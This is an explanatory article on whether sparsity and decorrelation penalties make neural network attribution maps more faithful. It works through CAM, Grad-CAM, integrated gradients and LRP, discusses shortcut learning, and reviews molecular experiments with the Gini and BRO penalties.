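# Sparsity and decorrelation penalties for more faithful neural network explanations: when they help

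## Attribution maps, faithfulness and the penalties meant to improve them

A neural network can learn to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, a hexagon of six carbon atoms. An attribution method then scores each atom's contribution to a prediction, and these scores form an attribution map. Anyone can check the map on this task because the dataset is constructed so that the ring atoms determine the label. A perfect map would mark those six atoms and no others.

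In most real uses, nobody knows the correct attribution. A chemist who wants to make a drug candidate more soluble needs to know which atoms drive a prediction of low solubility, and a map that spreads its scores over the whole molecule doesn't help. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) blamed confusing maps on two properties of the network: its internal features correlate with one another, and its predictions depend on too many of them at once. Their remedy was to add penalties, which are extra terms in the loss, the measure of error that a network is trained to minimise. A sparsity penalty pushes most weights, activations or attributions towards zero. A decorrelation penalty pushes parts of the network's internal features to be uncorrelated or orthogonal. Researchers have since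 tried both kinds on photographs and text as well as molecules.

### From inner numbers to a map

A graph neural network treats a molecule as a set of atoms with links between them, and each layer updates every atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. After the last of these layers, each atom has a list of, say, 128 numbers. These lists form the rows of a matrix H, which is the molecule's representation at that layer. Each column of H is a channel, a single feature with a value at every atom, so it can be shown by colouring the atoms in a drawing of the molecule. Image networks have the same structure, with grid squares in place of atoms.

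The network pools H by averaging or summing each channel over all positions. A final linear layer, the readout, then computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the pooled channels.

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, amounts to swapping the order of two sums. Write $h_{ik}$ for the value of channel k at position i, and $w_k^c$ for the readout weight of channel k for class c. Then the class score is

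$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_i h_{ik} = \sum_i \sum_k w_k^c h_{ik}$$

and the inner sum on the right is the CAM score of position i:

$$M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c h_{ik}$$

The scores of all positions add up to the class score, apart from a constant bias term, so CAM accounts exactly for the network's last step but not for the earlier ones. By the last layer, an atom's row already contains information from its neighbours, and Henderson and colleagues note that each further graph layer can spread an explanation out more.

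CAM needs a network that pools and then applies a single linear layer. Rebuilding standard image classifiers that way usually cost Zhou and colleagues one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the readout weight with the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the Z positions of a channel:

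$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{ik}}, \qquad L_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c h_{ik}\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero; without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. On a network with CAM's structure, $\alpha_k^c$ equals the readout weight up to a constant factor, so Grad-CAM produces the CAM map with negative values set to zero. For molecules, *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues) used a variant that multiplies activations by gradients for each atom, either at the last layer or averaged over all layers.

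Two other methods work on the input itself. Input gradients score each input number by how fast the class score changes with it, often multiplied by the number's own value. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulate those gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x,

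$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

so that the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs F(x) and F(x′).

### A faithful map can fall in the wrong place

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the trained network relies on, while localisation is the degree to which the map falls on a region that people have marked as the correct evidence. When a model uses a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the evidence people intend the model to use, a faithful map highlights the shortcut and therefore localises poorly.

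The classic example of a faithful map with poor localisation comes from a horse classifier. Roughly one fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, carry a watermark in the lower left corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier whose map marked this watermark. Editing out the watermark stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design, and the deep network in the same comparison relied mostly on the objects. But neural networks can learn this shortcut too. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network, trained to separate horses from other images, whose maps marked the watermarks as well as bars, grids and fences.

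*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for molecules. The researchers labelled molecules by 16 artificial rules and trained networks to predict the labels. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group (a benzene ring attached to something else). On held-out molecules the network was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but its attribution maps scored only 0.7 on the corresponding measure. To check whether the maps or the network was at fault, the researchers took a molecule to which the network gave a probability of 0.97, found ring atoms with misplaced attribution scores, and inserted one extra carbon between those atoms and the amine. The probability fell to 0.20, even though the molecule still contained all three groups.

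They found at least one such edit for every rule whose maps had scored badly, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. This is good evidence that the odd maps reflected a real problem in the networks, though a stricter test would also involve editing atoms the map left blank and checking whether the prediction stayed the same.

Suppressor variables, like shortcuts, can cause a faithful map to have poor localisation. A suppressor variable is an input that carries no information about the label on its own but helps a model cancel noise in another input. For example, a network might use a patch of background to estimate the lighting level and subtract it from the object's brightness. The network relies on the patch, so a faithful map marks it.

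A gain in localisation is therefore hard to interpret. The penalised network may now use the ring where it used to use something else, which would make it a better network. It may compute much the same thing as before, and the attribution method now describes it better. Or the scores may have moved onto the ring while the network still relies on the shortcut, which would make the map worse than before. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate a model's errors from those of the attribution method.

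Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues deliberately damage the training data and use "faithfulness" to mean whether the quality of the maps falls along with the network's performance. Their "attribution accuracy" measures how well the maps locate known evidence.

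### How researchers score a map

Attribution AUROC, which McCloskey and colleagues introduced as "attribution AUC", measures localisation. It is the area under the ROC curve when evidence atoms are labelled 1, other atoms are labelled 0, and all atoms are ranked by score. This equals the chance that a random evidence atom outranks a random other atom, with ties counting half. Only the order of the scores matters. In one of their examples, the six atoms of a phenyl group score 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the next atom scores 0.03, so the AUROC is 1.0 even though three of the six carry most of the score. Where a molecule contains the fragment more than once, they take the best result over all valid answers, which raises the expected AUROC of a random map somewhat above 0.5.

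The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), is cruder. It counts a hit if the map's highest point lies inside the region that annotators marked, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of hits.

The pointing game and AUROC can give very different scores to the same sparse map. Suppose a map gives one ring atom a score of 1 and every other atom 0. This is a complete success in the pointing game, but the AUROC is only about 0.58, barely better than chance, because the other five ring atoms tie with the rest of the molecule.

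Deletion and insertion curves are meant to measure faithfulness and require no annotation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed them in *RISE*, where they objected to localisation scores using the example of a car on a road. If the classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a score based on a box around the car would mark the map down for correctly highlighting the road. The deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, most important first. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as good. The insertion curve tracks the same probability as pixels are added in the same order, and here a steep rise and a large area count as good.

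Deletion and insertion scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value but start insertion from a blurred image, because the classifier can label an oval patch on a blank canvas a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the concern that scores may drop only because the network was not trained on such damaged images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that when insertion starts from a black image, a more spread-out map brings in more secondary information and scores better. Sparse maps are therefore at a disadvantage on this test, however faithful they are.

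Penalties also make the curves harder to interpret. Petsiuk and colleagues used the curves to compare attribution methods on the same networks, but training with a penalty produces a different network. If that network is more fragile when pixels are removed, its deletion curve will be steeper for the same map.

### Where a sparsity penalty can act

The standard sparsity penalty is the L1 norm. For any list of numbers z, training minimises

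$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where λ sets the strength. The push towards zero stays constant however small a number gets, so many numbers end up at or very near zero. The list z can stand for four different things.

- The weights of the network's layers. This removes connections, but a network with few connections can still have activations everywhere.
- The activations, meaning the entries of H. These change with every input, so two molecules may use different channels.
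- The readout weights. Fewer channels reach the prediction and the CAM sum has fewer terms, though nothing stops a surviving channel from covering the whole molecule.
- The attributions. This is the most direct route to a sparse map and also the most open to suspicion, since training now shapes the very scores that people want to use as evidence about the network.

Henderson and colleagues chose the readout but rejected L1 there, on the grounds that penalising the size of the weights directly damages performance when the network predicts a quantity and not a class. They used the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For the n readout weights of one task, with $\bar{w}$ as the mean of their absolute values, it is

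$$g = \sum_{j}\sum_{j'} \frac{\big|\,|w_j| - |w_{j'}|\,\big|}{2(n^2-n)\,\bar{w}}$$

This measure is 0 if all weights have the same size and 1 if all but one are zero. Doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. Training divides the task loss by $g^m$, where g is the average of the measure over tasks and m is 5. This multiplies the loss by 32 when g = 0.5 but by only 1.7 when g = 0.9, so the pressure towards unequal weights is strong early in training and fades as g rises.

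### Decorrelation penalties and their first purpose

Most decorrelation penalties are versions of one expression, the distance between a matrix of inner products and the identity matrix:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert ZZ^{\top} - I \rVert^2$$

The rows of Z are the vectors to compare, and each entry of $ZZ^{\top}$ is the inner product of two rows. The penalty is zero when $ZZ^{\top}$ equals the identity, which means that every row has length one and every pair of rows is orthogonal. If one first subtracts each row's mean, orthogonal rows are uncorrelated. Whitening reaches a similar state without a penalty by applying a linear transformation that makes all features uncorrelated and gives them unit variance.

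The penalty's effect depends on what the rows of the matrix represent. With channels as rows, it penalizes channels that respond to the same atoms, and if the values are never negative, orthogonal channels cannot both be active on any atom. With positions as rows, it penalizes similar representations of different atoms. This is a poor fit for a benzene ring, whose carbons are much alike, and a standard graph network gives atoms in symmetric positions identical rows that no penalty can make different. With samples as rows, it penalizes similar representations of different molecules, even if both contain the ring.

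This confusion occurs in Batch Representation Orthonormalization (BRO), a penalty that Henderson and colleagues define for each molecule as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert HH^{\top} - I\rVert_2$. They want the channels to be independent of each other, but they index $H$ with atoms first and channels second, so $HH^{\top}$ compares atoms. Comparing channels would require $H^{\top}H$, and then the penalty could not reach zero on a small molecule, because 128 channels cannot be mutually orthogonal across only 20 atoms.

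None of this began with explanations. The first purpose of such penalties in supervised deep networks was to reduce overfitting, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, had noticed that more training data and dropout (switching off random units during training) both reduced overfitting, and that the correlation between activations fell at the same time. They asked whether reducing the correlation directly would help. Their penalty, DeCov, takes the covariance matrix C of the activations across a batch of examples and penalises everything off its diagonal:

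$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert C\rVert_F^2 - \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\right)$$

DeCov compares channels, each represented as a vector whose entries come from the examples in the batch. Unlike the identity form, it sets no target length for these vectors, and a network could minimise it by setting all activations to zero if the task loss did not prevent that.

One DeCov experiment resembles the problem of shortcuts. A network had to name two handwritten digits placed side by side. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but the test data removed that link. Test accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% for the plain network, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. On the left digit, which the bias affected less, DeCov's advantage over dropout was about half as large. These results fit the idea that decorrelation weakens a false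 cue, but the experiment measured accuracy, not where attribution maps placed importance.

*Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues, 2016) introduced OrthoReg, which moved the penalty from activations to weights. It compares the weight vectors of the units in a layer and, in its preferred form, pushes apart only those that point in similar directions. It was attractive partly because it needs less computation. For a 110-layer image network, Rodríguez and colleagues counted about a million times fewer operations than with DeCov. Error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 6.55% to 6.29%. But if a layer's inputs are correlated, its outputs generally will be too, even when its weight vectors are orthogonal.

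### The hypothesis

Henderson and colleagues' reason for carrying these tools over to explanations comes straight from the CAM formula. The map is a sum of channels, each multiplied by its readout weight. A sparse readout leaves few terms in the sum, and decorrelated channels keep the terms from repeating one another. For that reason they expected the benefit mainly for CAM and its relatives. The broader hypothesis is that training with a sparsity or decorrelation penalty makes attribution maps more faithful, and it contains three claims:

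1. The map improves.
2. The penalty is the cause.
3. The network's accuracy on its task survives.

The first claim is incomplete without a named measure. Most experiments report localisation, but researchers dispute whether that is evidence of faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

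Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues saw attribution accuracy decline late in training, even without overfitting, and on some tasks regularisation changed attribution accuracy independently of predictive performance. They present these observations as anecdotal. If they hold generally, a penalty that only slows training could be mistaken for one that improves the representation. A convincing experiment would repeat training from several random initialisations and include an unrelated regulariser as a control.

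The experimenter partly decides how much accuracy to lose. Henderson and colleagues set the strength of both penalties by judgement, looking for the largest values that "did not degrade evaluation metrics too much". Stronger penalties might have given better maps of a worse network, so a gain in the map means little unless accuracy is also reported. BRO also slowed training, which typically took four times as long with the penalty on the last graph layer alone.

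## What theory says a sparse or decorrelated representation can change

The argument for both penalties is that a map becomes cluttered when its channels repeat one another or too many of them contribute to the prediction. In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to gradients. They say that correlated features spread gradients across redundant dimensions instead of concentrating them on informative ones, which blurs the map. They don't derive this, and a few small calculations show that only part of it holds.

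### Effective rank and diffuse gradients

The diffusion argument applies when the channels have a low effective rank, a measure that comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*. Ordinary rank counts every direction in which the data vary at all, however slightly. Effective rank takes the size of the variation into account. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the channels' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, and let $p_i$ be each one's share of the total. Then

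$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d, the number of dimensions, if every direction has an equal share. For two channels with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the principal directions have shares of 0.95 and 0.05, so the effective rank is 1.22 although the ordinary rank is 2. At a correlation of 0.99, the effective rank is 1.03.

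But channels can have a low effective rank without being correlated. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotations leave effective rank unchanged. Rotating the first pair by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated channels with variances 1.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is still 1.22. The DeCov penalty acts only on covariances between different channels, so it is already zero for the rotated pair. Whitening would raise the effective rank to 2 because it also equalises the variances.

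To see whether redundancy blurs a map, take the extreme case of two channels that are exact copies of one feature f(x), with readout weights a and 1 − a. (This calculation is the author's own, as are the other small numerical examples below unless a source is named.) The gradient with respect to one channel is a and with respect to the other is 1 − a, so the network has indeed split the credit. But an attribution map shows pixels or atoms, and the chain rule adds the two parts together again on the way back to the input:

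$$a\,\nabla f(x) + (1-a)\,\nabla f(x) = \nabla f(x)$$

The result doesn't depend on a, and neither does the CAM map, because both copies have the same value at every position. Duplicate channels split the credit among themselves inside the network without blurring the map.

### One map, many sets of channels

What holds for duplicates holds for any invertible mixing of the channels. The following derivation, also the author's own, applies a standard fact about linear layers to the CAM formula. Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace the representation h at each position by Ah, and replace the readout w by $A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of A times w. The CAM score of the position is then

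$$(A^{-\top}w)^{\top}(Ah) = w^{\top}A^{-1}A\,h = w^{\top}h$$

Every position keeps its score, so neither the prediction nor the CAM map changes.

Take two positions with representations (1,0) and (0,1), a readout w = (2,1), and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The CAM scores are 2 and 1. In the new basis, meaning the new set of channels, the positions have representations (1,0) and (1,1), and the readout is (2,−1). The scores are 2·1 − 1·0 = 2 and 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, as before. Yet the channels look quite different. In the first basis their values over the two positions are (1,0) and (0,1), which are orthogonal. In the second they are (1,1) and (0,1), which overlap, with an inner product of 1. An orthogonality penalty is zero for the first network and positive for the second, while the map is the same. (Subtracting each channel's mean reverses the comparison: the first pair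 then has a correlation of −1 and the second pair a covariance of zero, because one of its channels is constant.)

A network can even satisfy both kinds of penalty completely while its CAM map stays exactly as cluttered as before. We can whiten the channels and then rotate them until the readout vector points along just one of them, adjusting the readout at each step so that the map doesn't change. Rotation keeps whitened channels uncorrelated, so the network ends up with perfectly decorrelated channels and a single nonzero readout weight, which gives it a Gini measure of 1, the maximum.

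Grad-CAM behaves the same way, because its average gradients transform as the readout does. Input gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function from input to output, not on the channels.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a converse. If two networks produce identical scores through linear readouts without bias terms, their final representations are related by an invertible matrix and their readouts by its inverse. The theorem requires a full-rank readout matrix and at least as many outputs as channels. A language model with tens of thousands of output words can meet these conditions, but a benzene classifier with one output and 128 channels can't. The classifier's representation can therefore also vary in directions that don't affect the readout's output, and these add nothing to the CAM score.

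Training won't necessarily satisfy a penalty through such a harmless change of channels. A layer that ends in ReLU can't output negative numbers, which rules out most rotations. The changes it can still make without altering what the network computes are mainly reordering the channels and multiplying them by positive constants. So the easiest way for the network to lower its loss under a penalty may well be to compute something different. But a lower correlation or a sparser readout is not by itself evidence that the map has improved.

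### The position of information before pooling

A penalty can improve an input-gradient or integrated-gradients map only by making training find a different function. CAM depends on the score at each position, so two networks that give the same total scores for every input can still produce different CAM maps if they divide those totals differently among the positions.

Suppose a molecule has two atoms with input values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network should output their sum. One network represents each atom by its own value. Another averages the neighbours first, so it represents both atoms by $(x_1+x_2)/2$. After sum pooling, both networks output $x_1+x_2$ on every input. For the input (1,0), CAM gives (1,0) for the first network and (0.5,0.5) for the second, while integrated gradients from a zero baseline give (1,0) for both.

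A penalty could therefore sharpen a CAM map by discouraging graph layers from blending atoms, even if the predictions stay the same. This may be the best theoretical case for BRO, which Henderson and colleagues wrote as a comparison of atoms. BRO penalises the distance between $HH^{\top}$ and the identity matrix. That distance is 1 for the unmixed network and about 1.12 for the mixed one, so BRO slightly favours the sharper map. Rotating the channels doesn't change $HH^{\top}$, so it doesn't change the penalty either. If BRO helps, it is more likely because it keeps the atoms distinct than because it decorrelates the channels.

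### Methods that depend on the choice of channels

Some attribution methods do give different maps in the two bases. Henderson and colleagues tried one called TopRep, which is CAM with all but the largest readout weight set to zero. In the example above, it keeps the weight 2 in both bases. That weight's channel has values (1,0) in the first basis and (1,1) in the second, so the map changes from (2,0) to (2,2). A penalty can help such a method without changing the function, by making training settle on channels that can be read one at a time. This helps anyone who wants to look at single channels, but the benefit doesn't carry over to the full CAM map.

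Sundararajan and colleagues required that attribution methods not depend on such details. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, a method must give the same map for any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Input gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives through a network's intermediate quantities gives the derivative of the whole network, whatever those quantities are. Integrated gradients also satisfy it, since they only add up gradients. CAM satisfies it when the networks differ only by a change of basis, but not in general, as the two-atom example shows.

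Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fails as well. It starts from the class score and passes it back through the layers, giving each unit a share that depends on how much the unit contributed to the layer above. DeepLIFT, a related method, works with differences between a unit's activation on the input and on a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure of both methods to these finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't generally hold. Their counterexample is a pair of small networks:

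$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks produce the same output for every input. At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, with zero as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second.

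LRP's dependence on the basis varies with its propagation rule. The basic rule divides the score in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative. In the example with w = (2,1), it assigns 2 and 1 to the two positions in both bases. The popular z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. In the second basis, the first channel contributes 2 at each position and the rule ignores the second channel's −1, so it splits the total score of 3 evenly between the positions.

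| Map | First basis, w = (2,1) | Second basis, w = (2,−1) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Largest weight only | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Sum of absolute contributions | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |

Taking absolute values before adding up the channels can even reverse the order of the positions, as the last row of the table shows.

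Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, show how large the effect can be in a real image network. They cut all connections between some regions of an image grid and a given output, so that these regions cannot influence it. Then they inserted an extra linear layer before the classifier. Two of its units collect the activations from the disconnected regions, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Their effects on the next layer cancel, so the network computes the same function as before. However, LRP with the z⁺ rule now assigns nearly all the attribution to the disconnected regions. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce those two units, but the construction rules out any general guarantee for the z⁺ rule.

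LRP has another weakness that matters for readout penalties. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested a range of methods, including LRP, that replace the gradient with modified backpropagation rules. They found that the explanations from every method except DeepLIFT did not depend on the parameters of later layers. Because the readout is the last layer, a Gini penalty on it could change these explanations only indirectly, through what the earlier layers learn while the penalty is applied.

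### How decorrelation can change what a network learns

A change of channels doesn't change the function a network computes, but it does affect training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make this point about invertible transformations of activations in general in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if the model has more parameters than the data can determine, the final solution depends on the scale of each direction. Whitening changes those scales and therefore affects a linear model's training, while rotation does not.

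Decorrelation can improve explanation maps in a way that doesn't rely on diffuse gradients. Suppose one channel detects an object and another detects its usual background. Both have unit variance, their correlation is 0.9, and the label depends only on the object, so the ideal readout is (1,0). The direction in which the two channels vary together has a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which they differ has a variance of 0.1, so gradient descent learns the shared part of the readout 19 times faster than the difference.

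Both weights start at zero and at first rise together towards 0.5. The background's weight falls back only much later. By the time the model has learned 98% of the shared part, the weights are 0.58 for the object and 0.40 for the background, and a CAM map faithfully shows that the model relies on both. If the channels are whitened first, the model learns all directions at the same rate. After the same amount of training, the weights in the original channels are 0.86 for the object and 0 for the background, which never enters the map.

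In this linear example the benefit is temporary, because the unwhitened model would also reach (1,0) with enough training. Experiments that compare networks after a fixed number of training steps could therefore show an effect that longer training would erase. Whitening also magnifies every low-variance direction, whether it distinguishes an object from its background or contains only noise.

The method also needs some training examples in which the object or the background appears without the other. When they always occur together, the difference between them has no variance, and no rescaling can recover it. A penalty that compares channels across examples can then make the network merge the two channels or drop one, but the data don't indicate which one to drop. A penalty that compares channels across positions has no effect here, because the object and the background already occupy different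 positions.

### A sparse network can keep only the background

A sparsity penalty faces the same lack of information, and it forces a choice. Imagine a classifier for seabirds whose training photographs always show them over water, while the photographs of other birds never contain water. One channel has the value 1 at the bird. Another has the value 2 at the water, perhaps because water covers more of the picture and is easier to detect. Both are zero for other birds. The score should be 1 for a seabird, so any readout with

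$$w_{\text{bird}} + 2\,w_{\text{water}} = 1$$

fits the training data perfectly. Among these, gradient descent from zero with no penalty reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.2, 0.4). An L1 penalty selects the smallest sum of absolute values, which is (0, 0.5).

The unpenalised model's CAM assigns 0.2 to the bird and 0.8 to the water, while the sparse model's assigns 0 to the bird and 1 to the water. The sparse model's map is as concentrated as possible. It is also faithful, because removing the bird changes nothing and removing the water reduces the score to zero, but it highlights the water when it should highlight the bird. On a photograph of a seabird on land, the unpenalised model still gives a score of 0.2, while the sparse model gives 0. Accuracy on test photographs from the same source would not reveal the sparse model's complete reliance on water.

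If the bird had the larger channel, the penalty would keep the bird instead and the map would improve. The outcome depends on which feature is stronger in the representation, and shortcut features are often stronger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments that separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract it. Networks sometimes preferred the more available feature even when it predicted the label less well. This bias was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grew with depth.

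*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer ReLU network trained without a sparsity penalty. The true rule is exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, but the data also contain a simpler linear cue that predicts the label. The cue competes with the true feature during training and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is at its maximum strength. A penalty that then keeps only the strongest channels would preserve the network's reliance on the cue. The Gini penalty might reinforce that reliance, since it acts most strongly early in training, when a network tends to have learned only its easiest features.

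A sparsity penalty also favours a shortcut that can replace several pieces of real evidence. If a label depends equally on a bird's beak and its wings, and one background channel equals the sum of the two, then using the beak and wings adds two units of L1 penalty, while using the background adds one. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) warn of this case in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, which analyses linear readouts over a mixture of causal features and shortcuts. They also point out that when a causal feature and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, L1 may keep only the shortcut and make the problem worse.

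Hong and colleagues contrast L1 with an L2 penalty on squared weights, and claim that L2 never increases the shortcut's weight. That claim is too strong. In the object and background example, with a correlation of 0.9 and a label that equals the object channel, a fully trained linear model without a penalty has weights of 1 on the object and 0 on the background. Minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of squared weights gives 0.725 and 0.225, so L2 has introduced the shortcut. Replacing that penalty with 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights gives 0.9 and 0. L1 can be the right choice when the real evidence predicts the label better than the shortcut does. Even then, removing the background may reduce accuracy if it also acts as a suppressor variable, which cancels noise in the object channel.

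When two features are equally good, chance decides which one a sparsity penalty selects. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version of this for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. If two features are equally accurate proxies for one hidden cause, the lasso tends to select either with equal probability. The next feature it adds is probably not the other proxy, so only one of the two gets credit.

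Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, put this in general terms. If equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no method can rank all features, reflect each individual model and stay the same after retraining. They describe the imbalance between the features as infinite for the lasso at any positive correlation. That holds only under their assumptions about how features share the signal, because a weakly penalised lasso keeps both features when each adds information. But the impossibility result requires only the opposing rankings. A sparse seabird classifier with evenly matched channels could produce a clean map of the bird after one training run and a clean map of the water after the next, each faithful to its own network. Averaging over many runs makes the ranking stable but leaves the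 bird and the water tied.

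## Tests on molecules, where the correct atoms are known

Molecules are good for testing these arguments because a chemical rule can fix in advance which atoms determine the label. Almost all the molecular evidence on BRO and the Gini penalty comes from one group, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari at the drug company Bayer. They tried the sparsity penalty on its own in a 2020 workshop paper. In 2021 they added BRO, and also introduced a benchmark where the correct atoms are known and a new survey of chemists. On the benchmark's benzene task, the Gini penalty modestly improved one attribution method, while BRO made almost no difference.

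### A sparse readout for quantum chemistry

In *Gini in a Bottleneck*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2020) started from a graph network that predicts many molecular properties at once. A fully connected layer usually mixes the pooled channels before the readout. They removed this layer so that each readout weight belonged to a single channel, then applied the Gini penalty to those weights.

They trained the network on QM9, a public dataset of about 134,000 small molecules with calculated quantum-mechanical properties. One of these is the energy of the HOMO, the highest-energy orbital that contains electrons. After training, only about a dozen channels mattered for predicting this energy. To check that these channels made chemical sense, the researchers combined them into a map and compared it with the Fukui function, which gives the change in each atom's share of the electrons when the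 molecule loses or gains one. They show this comparison for one molecule, where both maps single out the hydroxyl group (an oxygen with a hydrogen attached). One example can't establish a pattern, and they don't show a map from the unconstrained network for comparison.

The effect on accuracy varied widely between properties:

| Property | Error, original network | Error, sparse readout | Change |
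|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO energy (hartree) | 0.00609 | 0.00606 | −0.5% |
| LUMO energy (hartree) | 0.00681 | 0.00716 | +5% |
| Dipole moment (debye) | 0.615 | 0.604 | −2% |
| Polarisability (bohr³) | 1.961 | 2.567 | +31% |
| Heat capacity (cal/mol K) | 0.846 | 1.112 | +31% |
| Internal energy (hartree) | 10.544 | 13.077 | +24% |

(The LUMO is the lowest empty orbital.) The large losses are all on properties that grow with the size of the molecule. One possible reason is that the network pooled each channel by its mean and maximum, neither of which directly records the number of atoms. The network then has to infer size from many channels, and a sparse readout uses fewer of them. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the missing layer, because the sparse network differs from the original in both.

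### How the Gini penalty trades accuracy for sparsity

The 2021 paper uses a slightly different Gini formula and a weaker exponent. Take four readout weights of sizes 4, 2, 1 and 1. The six pairs differ by 2, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which adds up to 10, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, which makes 20. The mean weight is 2 and n is 4, so

$$g = \frac{20}{2\,(4^2-4)\cdot 2} = \frac{20}{48} \approx 0.42$$

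Henderson and colleagues divide the task loss by $g^5$, which here multiplies it by about 80. The workshop version replaces $2(n^2-n)$ with $2n^2$ and raises the exponent from 5 to 10. For the same weights, this gives g = 0.31 and multiplies the loss by more than 110,000.

The trade-off between accuracy and sparsity matters more than the size of these multipliers. Minimising $L/g^m$ is the same as minimising its logarithm, $\ln L - m \ln g$. With m = 5, a 1% rise in g therefore offsets a rise of about 5% in the task loss. With m = 10, it offsets about 10%, so training pushed the workshop network harder to trade accuracy for sparsity.

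The division also ties the penalty to the task. The gradient of $L/g^m$ is

$$\frac{\nabla L}{g^m} - \frac{m\,L\,\nabla g}{g^{m+1}}$$

and the second term, which pushes the weights apart, is proportional to the task loss itself. On an easy classification task the loss approaches zero and the push towards sparsity disappears with it. The first term is the ordinary task gradient multiplied by $1/g^m$. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty therefore also acts like a much higher learning rate early in training, though optimisers that normalise the size of gradients largely cancel this.

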